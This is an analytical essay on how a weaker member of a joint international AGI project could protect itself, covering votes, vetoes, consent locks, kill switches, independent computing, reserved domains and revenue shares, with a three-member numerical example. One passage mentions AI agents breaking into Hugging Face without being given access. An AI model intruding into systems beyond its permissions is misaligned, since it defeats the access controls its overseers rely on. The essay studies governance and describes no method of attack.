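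The voting formula matters a lot to a member that falls behind. If votes follow the computing power each member contributes, that member loses votes just when it needs them. A formula based on use might give it more votes at first, because a member with no AI of its own has to use the shared one more. But suppose three members start with equal use, then one doubles its use while the other two increase theirs eightfold. The slower member's share of the votes drops from 33 to 11 percent. Capping each member at 40 percent would raise that to 20, but the other two would still have 80 percent between them.

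Adjustable shares thus reassure the growing members, who can gain influence without breaking the agreement, but they do much less to reassure the declining one. The United States could accept the formula partly because everyone expected its lead in satellites to shrink. Forethought notes that the United States may be less willing to trade away later influence if its lead in AI is growing.

Forethought's plan for a joint AGI project fixes how the equity is divided. The United States would hold 52 percent, the other eight founding members would share 15 percent, countries that follow the project's rules would get 10 percent, and the remaining 23 percent would be for sale. Most decisions would need a simple majority of votes, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as limits on the AI's objectives and when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the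 agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

Companies could buy equity but not vote, so if they bought all 23 percent, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, just over the two-thirds needed to pass a decision. The other members' only real protection would then be the founders' rule, under which four of the nine founders could block a decision. But Forethought's draft treaty includes only the two-thirds requirement. Its list of major decisions also omits how to divide computing time, so a member that fell behind might help to block a change in the AI's objectives and still have no say over how much it could use the AI.

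Bullock (2025), in *Towards a Global Agency for Governing Artificial General Intelligence*, considers making a global agency the main controller of the AI. This could take control away from any single member, but a weak member would still need a say in who runs the agency.

Votes in an AI project can give information to a member that is losing power, but they let that member block decisions only if the rules require its consent and the other members can't change the AI without it.

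### Independent computing and consent locks

A separate army lets the weaker side secure something without anyone's permission. The closest AI equivalent is a member's own computing power and a model worth running on it.

AI capacity goes out of date quickly. If a member keeps chips equal to 20 percent of the project's, and the project doubles its stock each year while the member adds nothing, the member's chips will equal only 5 percent of the project's after two years. The member's capacity has to grow to remain a fallback. The agreement could give each member a fixed fraction of all new chips, delivered to its own territory, and a copy of each new version of the AI. The other members can't easily take back what they have already delivered, but each member has only their promise of future deliveries.

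Forethought's draft treaty would let members buy the most advanced chips, but they would still need approval for large training runs. The project could therefore lawfully keep members' fallback AI capacity small.

A consent lock, such as an encrypted AI that several members have to unlock together, puts each member in a position more like that of former rebels in a merged army, who can refuse to take part but can't do the army's job themselves. The protection this gives depends heavily on whether the lock controls changing the AI or running it. If the AI keeps running on the agreed terms until every member approves a change, a member can protect its position by doing nothing. If the AI stops unless every member renews its permission, a member has to threaten a shutdown that would also hurt itself.

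The same problem applies to the kill switches in Forethought's plan. Leaders of all the founding members would have access to switches that shut down the project's data centers, in case the United States tried to take them over. If a member with no other AI would get nothing from a shutdown, the others could cut its share to almost nothing and still expect it not to use the switch. Its threat to use the switch is more believable if it thinks the AI endangers its security, because it might then prefer that nobody had the system.

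Independent computing protects a member as a separate army would, but only while the computing stays useful. A lock is weaker because it lets a member obstruct the others but not manage without them.

### Domains the shared AI may not enter

A member of an AI project could bar the shared AI from certain decisions, data or resources unless the member consents, much as an autonomous region runs its own police and schools. The member might exclude its courts and military command, its citizens' health records, or the controls of its power grid.

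Intelsat's members kept something similar. They could own and operate the ground stations in their territory, and the satellites were of little use without those stations. GAO also notes that many of Intelsat's owners were the regulators who decided which satellite systems could enter their home markets. A member with few votes could therefore still refuse access to its territory.

With AI, the protection is similar where the owner can physically keep the system out. Engineers can leave a power grid disconnected from the shared AI, and a health ministry can keep its records on its own machines. But data that a member has already handed over for training is very hard to take back. A rule in the AI's instructions not to interfere with a member's affairs gives even less protection, because whoever can change the instructions can remove it. Forethought's draft treaty promises countries in good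 standing that members won't use AI to violate their sovereignty, but the promise alone can't stop a member that decides to break it.

An AI that is good at hacking could also get past a disconnected system's defenses, perhaps with help from an insider. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face had not been given access to it either.

Control over its home market gives a member some leverage as well as protection. If that market brings in a third of the AI's revenue, the other members have a good reason to keep that member satisfied. But if their economies grow much faster, its market may soon account for only a tenth, and they could manage without it. The protection is also limited, because a country that keeps the shared AI out of its factories can still lose its industries to competitors that use it.

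### Equity, access and revenue

A region that collects its own oil revenue can keep more of it than one that waits for the government to pay. A member that owns equity in a joint AI project also has to wait, because the project receives the money and the people who control the project decide when and how much to pay out.

Each member could instead sell the AI's services in its own territory, keep its share of the receipts and pass on the rest. If one withheld the others' money, they would have to act to recover it. But they could also cut off its service, much as Sudan could hold up South Sudan's oil because it controlled the pipeline.

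Intelsat's rules suggest partial protections. Everyone paid the same rates for the same type of use. Members also offset what they owed against what they were owed, so a member that was owed $10 million and owed $8 million might receive only $2 million. If Intelsat had stopped paying, the member could have withheld what it owed.

Intelsat paid its running costs before its investors. If an AI project did the same, the host's own company might do the development work and charge high fees, leaving little profit to share. A weaker member would be safer with a share of total sales, although it would still need to check the sales figures. A guarantee of access should also specify which version of the AI it covers and how soon access must be given, or the other members could meet their obligation with an old model.

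*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes developing AGI in one or more corporations whose shares people around the world could own. According to *Open global investment comparisons and critique*, foreign governments could invest too, and Bostrom regards the model as robust because it uses familiar property rights. Owners could sell these shares, and their holdings would not shrink just because they used less AI or had fallen behind technically.

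However, a foreign shareholder needs the host government to respect its property. Bostrom's model is designed to reduce the risk of expropriation, but that risk would grow if AI made the host powerful enough to ignore foreign retaliation. A minority shareholder also can't normally decide a company's policy, so under this model a declining member would get money but little control over the AI's objectives.

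Forethought's plan divides 10 percent of the equity among countries in good standing, including those that never join. Half would be divided equally and half by population. If about 190 countries qualified, one with 1 percent of the world's people would get roughly 0.08 percent of the equity, or about $760 million from a yearly profit of $1 trillion. This is a useful minimum for a country that would otherwise get nothing, but the members would decide by vote whether the country was still in good standing.

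Staying in the project could also become too expensive. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if trends continue. If the eight smaller founders split their 15 percent equally, each would owe about $19 billion for a run that size. Under Intelsat's interim rules, members could refuse to contribute beyond the original $200 million budget, but others could then pay in their place, and the quotas were adjusted to match. A member of the AI project that fell behind technically and economically could lose its influence in the same way if it couldn't pay.

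### Three equal principals, one of which falls behind

Suppose A, B and C sign a ten-year agreement with one vote each. Their shared AI produces 3 units a year, and each receives 1. After two years, C has lost its independent AI capacity because its chips are out of date and its researchers have left. A and B have expanded enough to produce all 3 units without C. C is still owed 8 units over the remaining eight years, which A and B could divide between themselves if they excluded C.

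If three members, A, B and C, control an AI by majority rule, A and B can vote to cut C out. A two-thirds requirement doesn't prevent this, because two of three members is exactly two-thirds. Nor does an encryption scheme that any two members can unlock. C needs a rule that requires everyone's consent, and a lock that A and B can't open without C's key.

Even that protects C only up to a point, because A and B could build a replacement. If a replacement cost 2, they would gain 6 by building it. C could persuade them to stay by accepting 0.25 a year, which adds up to the 2 they would otherwise spend. If a replacement cost 8 or more, C could keep its full share. A lock is therefore worth no more to C than the others' cost of getting around it, which is likely to fall as AI becomes cheaper to build.

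| C's protection | What happens if A and B turn against C |
|---|---|
| One vote in three | They outvote it |
| A veto that exists only in the treaty | They can ignore it |
| A veto backed by a key that only C holds | It protects C up to the cost of a replacement |
| Its own AI capacity | It is already gone |
| A copy of the shared AI | It is of little use without good chips |
| Data and systems that C never connected | They stay protected as long as C can keep the AI out |
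| Future dividends and computing time | They depend on A and B's goodwill |
| Money C has already received | C keeps it |

The last row suggests a remedy, which is to give C a larger share at the start. Suppose C could have earned 7 over the ten years by staying independent. Under equal shares, it can count on only 4, with 2 from the first two years and 2 from the lock, so it should refuse to join. If the agreement instead gives it 5 of the 6 that the project produces in those first two years, the 2 from the lock brings its total to 7, and A and B still receive 23 between them over the ten years. They would want C to wind down its own program as it received the money, for the same reason that a government wants rebels to disarm as they are paid.

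A and B might treat C fairly without any of these protections. Democracies sometimes respect the rights of weak partners, and allies may be useful in other ways. But in a scenario that Forethought's *AGI and World Government* calls speculative, the first project to build superintelligent AI could quickly build an army and disarm every other military power. The project might then give some of its power back, but only if it chose to. In that situation, even C's unconnected systems and bank deposits would be at risk.

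### What the protections cost

If every member has to approve a change, any member can block an urgent safety fix. It might distrust the diagnosis, or use the emergency to demand a larger share. Suppose each of nine members independently has a 5 percent chance of refusing. Requiring unanimity blocks the fix 37 percent of the time, while requiring six of the nine blocks it less than 0.1 percent of the time. The refusals might not be independent, especially if several members distrust the same host, but unanimity would still be much riskier.

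The members could agree in advance that a majority may always pause the AI or return it to the last version that everyone approved. Neither step lets the majority write new objectives. A pause could still hurt a member that relies entirely on the shared AI, and returning to an old version does not help if that version has the same flaw. Intelsat's 60-day limit on some deadlocks is a poor model because two months is a long time to leave a dangerous AI unrepaired, and a majority that wanted to change the objectives could wait out the limit.

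Members can also use independent capacity to build a rival project. In the example with three principals, letting every member keep its own chips would help A and B more than C, since they could use theirs to build the replacement. If that lowered the replacement's cost from 2 to 0.5, C's lock would protect only about 0.06 a year. It might be better to give extra capacity only to the member that expects to decline, but the others could not be sure that it wanted the chips for protection rather than a secret program. Giving each member a copy of the AI also creates more places to steal it from. A reader of Forethought's Intelsat report doubted that a multilateral project could keep the technology from spreading at all.

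Reserved domains have a similar drawback, because a member could more easily hide another AI in a data center that the shared AI and its inspectors may not enter. Guaranteed revenue is less dangerous, though it may tempt a member to stop contributing, since the member will be paid anyway.

| Kind of power sharing | How it protects the weaker side | AI equivalent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
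| Political | It learns of plans and can block them | Votes and vetoes over objectives, retraining and deployment | Stronger members can outvote it or build another AI |
| Military, separate forces | It can defend itself if the deal fails | Its own chips and models | They go out of date and can support a rival project |
| Military, merged forces | It can refuse to take part | A lock that needs its consent | It can obstruct urgent fixes, and a replacement gets around it |
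| Territorial | It controls things that others would have to seize | Data, decisions and systems closed to the shared AI | Hacking and economic competition can still reach them |
| Economic | It has income of its own | Equity, guaranteed access and a share of revenue | Whoever controls the AI can stop future payments and access |
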